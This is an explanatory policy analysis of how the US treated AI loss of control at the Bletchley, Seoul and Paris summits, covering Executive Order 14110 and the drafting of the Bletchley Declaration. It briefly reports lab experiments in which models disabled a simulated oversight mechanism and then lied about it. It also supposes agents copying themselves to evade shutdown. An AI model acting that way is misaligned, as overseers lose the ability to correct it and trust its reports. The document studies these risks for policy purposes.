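# The US Government's Position on Loss of Control of AI at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris Summits

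## What loss of control means and what a summit declaration commits a government to

At the AI summits, governments discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence, with companies and researchers present, and issue joint statements. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. France hosted the third in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026.

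Loss of control was one of the dangers on the summits' agenda from the start. It is the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intent. The United States endorsed wording about it at Bletchley and again at Seoul. In Paris it declined to sign the statement, which contained no such wording. Over the same years, the US executive branch (the president, the vice president, the White House offices and the federal departments) wrote and rewrote its own definitions of AI risk. Whether US diplomacy followed those definitions depends partly on what the terms mean, and people who work on AI risk use several of them loosely.

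### Misuse, accident, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with an AI system, such as getting a chatbot to help design a pathogen. The system has not malfunctioned, since it did what its user wanted. An accident involves no ill will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, describes failures such as legal briefs that cited nonexistent precedents and an AI agent (a system that takes actions itself instead of only producing text) that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool.

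Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In a small experiment described in the same survey, for example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had become competent at reaching a location, while its trainers thought they were teaching it to collect coins.

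Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against the intent of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, an agent might copy itself to servers its operators cannot reach and keep running after they try to shut it down. Laboratory experiments have produced some elements of this. In one study, when experimenters told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The experimenters could end the test at any time, so this was not a full loss of control.

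The coin agent was misaligned but entirely under control, since anyone could switch it off. Misalignment is the cause of loss of control that researchers discuss most, but there are others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans could lose control if AI caused enough disruption, even if no AI gained control in their place. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, if a person deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape oversight, whether out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of human restriction.

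*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that a future general AI aligned with human goals would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people. It also claims that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. If these claims are right, a government can reduce the risk of misalignment while increasing the risk of misuse, and a policy that mentions only misuse does not implicitly cover misalignment.

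### How wide the term is

Experts have not agreed on one definition of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published shortly before the Paris summit, reserved the term for hypothetical scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a much broader definition, "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which might include brief lapses.

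*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. In the loosest sense, even a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails is technically a loss of control event. One policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the concept "poorly defined to date". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports a search of the AI literature and other safety-critical industries that found no common definition people could act on in either. California's Senate Bill 53 still includes loss of control among the critical incidents that AI developers must report.

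The strictest definition of loss of control would exclude nearly every diplomatic phrase on the subject, because none specifies that the loss must be permanent. The loosest would count any call for "safe" or "trustworthy" AI as a warning about loss of control, which seems plainly wrong. If loss of control means a failure to correct or stop a system that is acting against intent, it need not be catastrophic or permanent, but it must involve a conflict between the system and its overseers. This definition also excludes what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls passive loss of control, in which societies hand over so many decisions to AI that people gradually lose control even though no system resists them.

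### Where drafters can put the danger

A statement about AI risk can attribute the danger to the user's purpose, the system's capability, or the system's own tendencies. "Terrorists may use AI to build weapons" is about purpose. "Advanced models may be able to break into computer networks" is about capability, and does not specify who or what would break in. "AI systems may deceive the people who supervise them" is about the system's tendencies.

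The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes nearly the same distinction when it lists three conditions that a loss of control scenario would require. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and someone must deploy it where it has the access and permissions to do harm.

References to a system's capability are ambiguous. The ability to attack a network is equally useful to a criminal and a misaligned system, so officials who worry about either can accept a sentence about capability, and a reader cannot tell from it which worry prevailed. At Seoul, ministers recognised severe risks from a system's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight. The word "propensity" makes clear that the risks include the system's own tendency to do so.

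A document may name one danger and omit another partly because the remedies differ, so an omission does not show that its writers thought the danger unreal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (those that arise from the way many people and systems interact), and concentrates on the first two. Its strategy against misuse is to test whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if so, to secure the model and restrict its deployment. Its strategy against misalignment begins with good oversight of the model itself. It gives less attention to mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should handle them, and to structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy.

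Governments have a further reason to be selective. Existing treaties cover misuse for chemical or biological weapons, but none covers loss of control, and experts disagree sharply about it. Some take human extinction seriously as an outcome, while others hold that systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch them first. An official could leave loss of control out of a text to avoid that dispute, because another government objected, or because he did not believe in it, and the omission alone would not show which reason applied.

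### How a summit text is made

The host typically circulates a draft, officials from the invited governments negotiate over it, and the governments then endorse the result. The Paris process is the best documented because of the European Union's procedures. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the European Commission showed drafts to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, collected written comments, and submitted a final version on 4 February. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published an intermediate draft dated 30 January, which named France and India as co-chairs at the top. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the member states finished voting to endorse the statement on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

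Bletchley seems to have worked in much the same way, with little left for the leaders and ministers to draft at the summit. The Washington Post's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks* (2023) described a "negotiated statement" between the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and 24 other nations, and James and Suleiman of Reuters reported that Britain published it on the opening day.

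Governments can also later join a finished declaration that they did not write. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, according to a note below the list of countries in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). India's National e-Governance Division reported similar late additions in *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

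Unlike New Zealand, the United States took part in the negotiations and is home to many of the leading AI companies, so its officials may well have shaped particular sentences. But the published declarations do not identify who proposed what. The US endorsement shows only that the government found a sentence acceptable. Showing that it wrote the sentence, or cared much about it, would require other evidence, such as a speech or a domestic order with the same content.

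A refusal to sign is even harder to interpret, because it applies to the whole text. Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason for refusing in Paris. Britain did not sign either, and *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes very different motives to the two governments.

### What endorsement commits the United States to

A summit declaration is a negotiated political statement that governments endorse without taking on a legal duty. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, the United States explained how it distinguishes such texts from treaties. American drafters use "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" only in binding agreements. The Bletchley text follows this practice, with governments using "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage" but not "agree".

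The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) describe non-binding instruments as having "political or moral weight, rather than legal force". Whether an instrument is binding depends mainly on whether the parties intend it to be, but its wording also matters. The regulations give the example of a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", which is too general to bind anyone, and much of what governments write at AI summits is about as general.

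Under the US Constitution, the president can enter into non-binding instruments without congressional approval. If an instrument could significantly affect foreign policy, the executive branch must normally send Congress the final text and publish it. The regulations exempt most texts from multilateral forums or meetings of senior officials, provided they become public within 30 days, and a summit declaration probably qualifies. An administration can therefore endorse a declaration with very little domestic procedure, and its successor can disregard it without breaking any law. The declaration still carries political weight, because a government that has publicly called something a severe risk will face questions if it later acts as though it were not.

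Several people and offices can speak for the executive branch abroad:

- The president holds the authority, and the vice president can represent him, as JD Vance did in Paris.
- The State Department conducts diplomacy, and its legal adviser's office decides whether a text amounts to a binding international agreement. Other departments consult the secretary of state.
- The Commerce Department houses the government's AI testing body, which began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), announced in November 2023, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. For international documents that Commerce negotiates, the US Department of Commerce has its general counsel make a preliminary judgment on whether they are binding.
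- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on technology and can represent him at international meetings.

Executive branch offices do not always use the same vocabulary. A vice president's speech and a technical document from the Commerce Department both express an executive branch position, but the speech may omit a risk that the document covers in detail. Comparing a declaration with several domestic sources is therefore safer than comparing it only with the most prominent one at the time.

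### Four questions for every text

Four questions make the summit declarations comparable with each other and with the definitions in use in Washington.

1. Does the text name loss of control?
2. Where does it locate the cause: in the user's purpose, the system's capability or the system's own tendency?
3. Does it attach any action?
4. Did the United States endorse it?

The answer to the first question is yes if a text mentions "issues of control", the Bletchley wording, or evading human oversight, even if it never uses the exact phrase "loss of control". A general wish for trustworthy AI is not enough. The second question can have more than one answer for a single text, or even a single sentence.

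What a declaration commits a government to depends on both the verb and its subject. Governments that "encourage" companies to be transparent have promised nothing themselves. Neither that statement nor a "plan to" identify risk thresholds by a certain date is enforceable, but others can check whether governments carried out the plan.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces a leaders' declaration endorsed by ten countries and the European Union, and a separate ministerial statement endorsed by 27 countries and the European Union. The United States endorsed both. Seoul also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises by AI companies about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. These do not count as commitments by the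 US government, because the Biden administration and the other leaders only took note of them in their declaration.

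## Executive Order 14110 and its definition of dangerous models, October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal departments under powers he already holds, so it did not need a vote in Congress. The order covered AI in almost every area where the federal government has a role, including hiring, hospitals and visas. It also defined a class of dangerous models and included the evasion of human control among the dangers.

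### The definition

Section 3(k) of the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), sets five conditions for a "dual-use foundation model". The model must:

- learn from broad data, as opposed to material for one narrow job;
- generally use self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of the data without human labels;
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output;
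- apply across a wide range of contexts;
- perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

The first four conditions fit most of the leading language models of the time, so whether a model counted depended mainly on the last.

The definition mentions modification because safety training is fragile. Companies often train models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can train those refusals away for a few hundred dollars, as Paul Scharre explains in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of annotations by experts at a national security think tank. The definition therefore covers a model even if its developer has added safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive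 Order*, thought the definition mostly excellent. His only serious objection was to the minimum size, since a model with 13 billion parameters might eventually be dangerous enough to qualify.

The order gives three examples of how a model's abilities could create a serious risk:

1. substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
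2. enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities;
3. "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

In the weapons example, the danger comes from a non-expert who wants a weapon. In the cyber example, it comes from whoever runs the operation. The word "enabling" suggests that this is someone other than the model, though a model that had escaped its developer could use the same skill. The control clause does not specify who evades control, and it is the only example in which the model itself may be the source of the danger.

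### Who does the evading

"Permitting" is an odd verb for a model that evades control by itself, and fits a tool better. For example, a trader might use a model to write false records that hide his automated trading system from the bank's compliance staff. The model would then have permitted an evasion that a person wanted. The other two examples also describe help that someone receives from a model. The definition's last sentence, which applies to all three examples, also implies a human user, because it refers to safeguards meant to stop "users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities".

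On the other hand, "human control or oversight" is an odd phrase if the one evading it is human. People who write about fraud refer to regulators or auditors, and have no reason to specify that the oversight is human unless a machine is being overseen. Early readers mostly took the clause to mean evasion by AI. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) paraphrased it as "allowing AI to evade oversight", and *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, referred to AI systems that evade human control by deceiving people.

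Their reading is probably better, but the wording allows the other. The clause can also cover a case that combines the two, in which someone deliberately modifies a model so that it deceives its overseers.

The definition in section 3(k) concerns a model's capabilities, including those it could have after easy modification, rather than its tendencies. The order does not use the phrase "loss of control", and the definition does not require that people be unable to regain control.

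### What developers had to report

The definition had legal consequences through section 4.2, which told the secretary of commerce to impose a reporting duty within 90 days. Its basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to fulfil certain orders in a national emergency. Companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or showed an intent to, had to give the government continuing information about:

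- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they protected those;
- the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and any safety measures the company had taken.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

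Self-replication is one way operators could lose control of a model. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) summarises the required test results with two examples, self-replication and help with bioweapons. But the interim list does not mention deception of human overseers, which is the only subject of the control clause.

The interim requirement covered only "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report. Understanding AI described a stronger requirement, under which developers would have to run red-team tests.

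The Commerce Department was also supposed to decide which models the duty applied to. Until it did, a developer had to report if training used more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ for a model that learned primarily from biological sequence data. This interim computing threshold took no account of what a model could do, so the control clause had no effect on who had to report while the threshold applied.

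According to Scharre, administration officials said they chose the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to cover future models but not existing ones. Leaked information suggested that GPT-4, the most powerful model at the time, was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that nobody had officially reported a general model above 10²⁶ by July 2024, although one biological model had probably crossed the lower threshold for such models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) reported that no model was yet known to exceed 10²⁶. President Trump had revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Companies may still have filed reports before the revocation, because the order also required them to report planned training.

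### A model above the threshold

Suppose that a company trains a language model with 200 billion parameters for 60 days, on a cluster of about 50,000 advanced chips. Tim Fist, another of the CNAS annotators, put the theoretical maximum of such a cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second, and typical use at 30 per cent of the maximum. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the training takes

10²⁰ × 0.30 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

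Because the company is over the threshold, it has to report its training plans and security measures. A separate rule covers clusters of this capacity if their internal network is fast enough, so the company also has to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Once the model exists, the company has to report who holds the weights and how it protects them.

Suppose the company's testers give the model access to several servers, and in 3 of 20 trials it copies itself to a second machine. The company must report that result to the government and describe any measures it took in response, but it can then release the model anyway. Scharre pointed out that the order did not require approval before deployment or specify what would happen if officials judged a company's safeguards inadequate. The order also set no penalty for failing to report. Stout (2023), in *Biden's AI Executive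 Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner*, reasoned that any penalty would have to come from the underlying law, the Defense Production Act, which allows fines of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

If the testers had also caught the model lying about what it had done, the interim list would not clearly have required the company to mention it. If the company had planned and completed only 30 days of training, it would have used about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations and would have had to report its cluster but not its model, however good the model was at deception.

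### How much of the order concerned control

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Leaving out the opening principles, the definitions and the closing provisions, those pages divide roughly as follows.

| Subject | Section | Pages, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 4 | 8.5 |
| Innovation and competition, including visas | 5 | 5.5 |
| Workers | 6 | 1 |
| Equity and civil rights | 7 | 3 |
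| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 8 | 3 |
| Privacy | 9 | 1 |
| The federal government's own use of AI | 10 | 5.5 |
| Leadership abroad | 11 | 1.5 |

Labour, discrimination, consumer protection and privacy together take up about as much of the order as safety and security. Most of the safety section is about misuse or the protection of infrastructure. The order required an evaluation of how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a study of biosecurity by the National Academies, and a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. It also required trials of AI for finding flaws in government software, and proposals for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical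 and several other threats, but these did not include evasion of human control.

The order refers explicitly to control in two places, the 14-word control clause and the 6-word item on self-replication. Mowshowitz put the whole order at a little under 20,000 words, so these references make up about one word in a thousand. That is a minimum, since some general phrases could also apply, such as the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" in the order's definition of red-teaming. Length is also a poor measure of importance in a legal text, where a short definition can matter more than several pages of requests for studies.

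### Substantive or marginal

Some commentators thought the control clause, or the concern behind it, was a major part of the order. Understanding AI called the order a "triumph for singularists", its name for people who believe that AI could threaten human existence within the next decade. It added that hardly anyone in Washington had taken that risk seriously a year earlier. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) quotes the definition but omits the weapons and cyber examples, keeping only the one about control.

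Stout also took the clause seriously, but he criticized it as a "catch-all threat" that could bring many general-purpose models under the order, and he feared that the reporting duty would discourage open-source development. The compute threshold reduced this problem in practice, at least initially. But the Commerce Department could have replaced the threshold at any point, and a rule based on the clause itself might have covered many more models.

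Others found little in the order about control. The same Understanding AI article observed that the order had "much less to say" about AI systems evading control than about weapons or cyberattacks. It suggested that this might be because a system clever enough to deceive people in the world may also be able to deceive its testers, so it was unclear how much the government could do. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center saw a strong focus on cyber, nuclear, biological and chemical threats, although the brief also listed evasion of oversight among the dangers in the definition. Mowshowitz noted that the statement of purpose did not mention existential risk and that the instructions on testing standards were entirely about misuse.

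The sceptics seem right about the action the order required. It gave federal departments several pages of instructions on weapons and several more on cyberattacks, but its only specific follow-up on control was the item on self-replication. Even so, the order listed evasion of human control alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as a possible serious risk to national security. Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative" but noted early signs of each in existing models. This official recognition matters more than the lack of a programme when comparing the order with summit declarations, which mostly list risks and require little.

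Section 11 of the order directed the secretary of state to lead efforts towards an international framework for managing AI's risks, and to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those that American companies had already made. In July 2023, leading developers had promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The section's passage on cross-border dangers covered disruption to critical infrastructure and malicious use, and did not mention control. The order therefore gave American officials approved wording on the evasion of human control two days before Bletchley, but did not tell them to seek similar wording from other governments.

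## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the summit. Some of these countries had played little part in earlier talks on AI. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank counted nine countries at the summit, including China, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, which had all worked on AI before.

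### The paragraph on frontier AI

The Bletchley Declaration begins with the benefits of AI, then turns to risks in daily life, listing fairness, privacy, bias and "appropriate human oversight" among the matters to address. The fourth paragraph in the UK government's published text covers frontier AI and warns of substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

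This sentence sorts risks by whether anyone meant to do harm, so deliberately building a system to escape its operators would presumably fall under misuse rather than "unintended issues of control." The governments join the two categories with "or" and do not rank them.

"Issues of control" alone could mean anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to a system that nobody can shut down. The words "relating to alignment with human intent" narrow it to misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what people want. The governments do not specify whose intent they mean. A chatbot that refuses a user's request for malicious code, as its developer intended, is aligned with the developer's intent but not the user's. The governments also do not mention whether anyone could correct or stop the system, which is the other part of loss of control.

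The governments say these problems arise partly because people do not fully understand what the models can do and so find it hard to predict. They are "especially concerned by such risks" in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Grammatically, "such risks" includes issues of control as well as misuse. That makes sense for cybersecurity, since a misaligned system could use hacking skills just as a criminal could, but biotechnology fits misuse much better than issues of control. The same sentence adds disinformation as a risk that frontier systems may amplify.

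The paragraph's strongest claim is that the models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments therefore accepted that a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it. Most worries about loss of control depend on this possibility, though "unintentional" also covers ordinary accidents, such as a faulty system shutting down a power grid.

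The declaration mentions control once more, in a paragraph on the responsibilities of developers. The governments "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". Companies could satisfy this by publishing a plan. The governments ask only for "context-appropriate" transparency, which leaves each company considerable discretion over what to publish.

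The declaration gives these answers to the four questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it name loss of control? | Yes, as "issues of control", in two places. |
| Where does it locate the cause? | In the user's purpose (misuse), in capabilities that people do not fully understand, and, less directly, in the system's own tendencies ("alignment"). |
| Does it attach any action? | Little. Governments encourage transparency from developers, and resolve to cooperate, support research and meet again in 2024. |
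| Did the United States endorse it? | Yes. |

### How the wording changed

Bloomberg obtained a draft of the declaration dated 16 October 2023, about two weeks before the summit. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of catastrophic harm* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted enough of the draft to compare it with the final text.

| Draft of 16 October | Final text |
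|---|---|
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |

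The second change matters most. The draft said that AI systems might seek influence at the expense of human control, which is close to what people mean by an AI takeover. The negotiators removed that idea from the final text and stopped calling misuse and control the most significant risks at the frontier. However, they kept the word "catastrophic", and the new reference to alignment still points to a mismatch between a system and the people it is supposed to serve.

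It is not publicly known who asked for these changes. A government may have doubted that AI systems could seek anything, or an adviser may have thought "alignment" was more precise. There is also no public evidence that the United States contributed to the wording, either for or against the references to control.

The British contribution is much clearer. Before the summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction named two categories of risk as the focus, "misuse risks" and "loss of control risks". The latter could come from advanced AI that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". The declaration has nearly the same pairing and also uses the word "aligned". The introduction refers to workshops in October as still to come, so Britain had probably settled on this scope before it circulated the draft.

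Britain also had some support from the European Commission. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the Commission wanted any agreed approach to match the EU's own legislation, including its coverage of the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and of advanced systems that escape control.

The American executive order and the declaration both address control, but the order uses none of the declaration's distinctive vocabulary. The order's definition of dangerous models refers to evading human control through deception, while the declaration's sentences on control mention neither evasion nor deception. The draft declaration's phrase "reduce human control" was closer to the order than the final wording is. These differences are weak evidence against American authorship, because a delegation can propose language that differs from its own government's documents, but they do suggest that nobody simply copied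 the order into the declaration. Officials were aiming to finish the text by 25 October, five days before Biden signed the order.

### Harris's speech in London

While delegates met at Bletchley on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London to about 250 guests from companies, universities and civil society. She defined AI safety as addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people (*Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

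She gave two examples of threats to humanity: AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale, and AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often called these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger humanity's existence. Both examples are most naturally read as misuse, with the danger coming from an attacker.

Harris included only misuse in what she called an existential threat, but others at the summit used the term more broadly. On the same day, Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a session at Bletchley on loss of control. The UK government's summaries of the discussions, in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), report that participants found current systems relatively easy to control and thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to substantially evade human oversight. But they could not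 rule out that future AI might pose an existential threat if it were "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled".

She then argued that other harms could also feel existential to the people who suffer them, and gave four examples:

- an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm;
- a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs;
- a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition;
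- a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact from fiction because of AI-enabled disinformation.

Her argument uses "existential" both for catastrophes that could end humanity and for harms, such as losing a healthcare plan, that could ruin or end one person's life. Using the same word for both does not show that they deserve equal attention. Her examples do support her more modest conclusion that a definition of AI safety limited to catastrophes would leave out serious harm that was already happening.

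None of her six examples involves a system that its operators cannot correct or stop. The insurer could switch off the faulty algorithm, and the police could stop using the facial recognition software. She came closest to loss of control with the general phrase "threats to humanity as a whole". When she mentioned oversight, she meant government oversight of technology companies.

*Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023), which a journalist travelling with Harris shared with other news organisations, includes a White House official's note on the reasoning behind her speech. According to the official, many people wanted governments to focus overwhelmingly on "catastrophic threats such as cyber-attacks or bioweapons". Even in summarising this opposing view, the official gave only two kinds of attack as examples of catastrophic risk. The official said the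 United States agreed that those risks were profound, but that Harris was using her visit to draw attention to harms such as bias and disinformation.

### What the delegation did at Bletchley

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke on the first day of the summit. In the prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, she attributed the dangers of the most advanced AI to misuse and to "risks these systems may not operate as we intend". The quoted phrase is the closest either official came in public in Britain to the declaration's wording on control, but it is broader than loss of control because it also covers ordinary malfunctions.

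At the end of her remarks, Raimondo compared AI with nuclear technology, on which rival superpowers had managed to cooperate. She asked every country to help "prevent misuse" and keep dangerous AI out of "the wrong hands", and she did not return to systems that behave in unintended ways.

Harris attended on the second day. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, described her as the last leader to arrive. On the way in, Harris told a reporter that the summit would make a difference, but did not answer when asked whether AI would "exterminate us". In the main session she sat beside Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and did not speak during the part that a journalist could watch.

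The rest was closed to the press, but a White House official described Harris's plans. At the first session, she planned to urge leaders to manage the full spectrum of risks and to promote tools for identifying AI-generated content, measures against discriminatory algorithms in lending, medicine and housing, and the new US AI Safety Institute. At the second, she planned to tell companies to put the wellbeing of customers, the security of communities and the stability of democracies before profit, and to insist on a role for civil society. The official's description did not include loss of control, though Harris may have discussed it in private.

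Harris told reporters afterwards that part of the American role had been "to require" some appreciation of the full spectrum of risks (*Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, 2023). She said disinformation was one of the biggest concerns of most leaders she had talked to. She again did not mention loss of control, and neither she nor Raimondo used the term in any of these public remarks.

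### The US AI Safety Institute

Both officials used the trip to announce the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department would set up within NIST. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would write guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating and reducing "dangerous capabilities", and would test models itself, including by red-teaming. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on watermarks for AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy.

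The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) put more emphasis on "evaluating the most advanced AI models". It said the institute would provide testing environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks, and would support the department's duties under the executive order. Raimondo also announced a consortium with universities, companies and non-profit organisations, and a formal partnership with Britain's new AI Safety Institute.

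None of these descriptions mentions loss of control. "Dangerous capabilities" is ambiguous, as references to capability usually are. It could include a model's ability to deceive its overseers, as in the executive order, but it could just as well mean the ability to help with bioweapons.

The institute was also one of seven initiatives in the White House announcement, and the only one mainly about the dangers of advanced models. The others included draft rules for the federal government's use of AI, a declaration on military AI that about 30 other countries had joined, more than $200 million from ten foundations for AI in the public interest, and a virtual hackathon to build tools against fraudulent AI phone calls.

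A narrower agreement on the second day covered testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists eleven governmental participants, including the United States and the European Union, and ten companies. China was not among them, and it was also absent from the later ministerial statement at Seoul. Fortune (2023) reported that Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, had said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions with like-minded countries.

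### An American view or a British priority

The endorsement could mean that the United States shared the concern about control and wanted other governments to recognise it. It could also mean that American officials accepted a British priority because it required little of them, while they promoted their own wider agenda.

The executive order is the best evidence that the concern was the US administration's own. The administration had written the evasion of human control into a legal definition before the summit, and federal departments had to act on that definition whatever happened at Bletchley. It is unlikely to have included this risk if it thought the risk was fantasy. Raimondo's remark about systems that may not operate as intended also shows that at least one member of the delegation thought the danger went beyond misuse.

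Britain had chosen the summit's focus on misuse and loss of control, and Harris spent most of her visit arguing for a broader one. The British paper left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international forums and to each country's domestic policy, but Harris talked about misinformation and bias at almost every opportunity. The Washington Post described her message as "in stark contrast" to the summit's agenda.

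Harris named cyberattacks and bioweapons as the existential dangers but did not mention loss of control, the other half of Britain's agenda. She may have meant only to add what the summit was missing, but that does not explain the omission well, because the summit was already covering cyberattacks and bioweapons too.

The evidence therefore suggests that Washington accepted a British priority, apparently without reluctance. American officials already recognised the risk at home and had no obvious reason to object to a sentence about it, but they did not make it part of their public message. Records of the negotiations could change this conclusion, for example if they showed that American officials had defended the references to control against another government.

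### Reception

Some critics thought the summit concentrated too much on remote dangers. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) criticised the sharp shift in discussion of AI governance towards existential and catastrophic risk since the release of ChatGPT, which it attributed partly to the influence of American technology companies. Frank reported similar objections from civil rights and labour groups, some of which believed that powerful companies had co-opted the idea of AI safety. He saw Harris's speech as arguably a more diplomatic version of the same criticism. Most of the civil society organisations in London for the summit met separately at the British Library because they were not invited.

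Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had objected in July that the term "frontier" was a moving target that excluded existing models from regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

These objections apply better to the summit's agenda than to the declaration, in which the governments called bias, privacy, fairness and the other everyday concerns "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". But almost all of the declaration's specific plans are about frontier AI, so a critic could fairly reply that it recognized the other concerns but planned little to address them.

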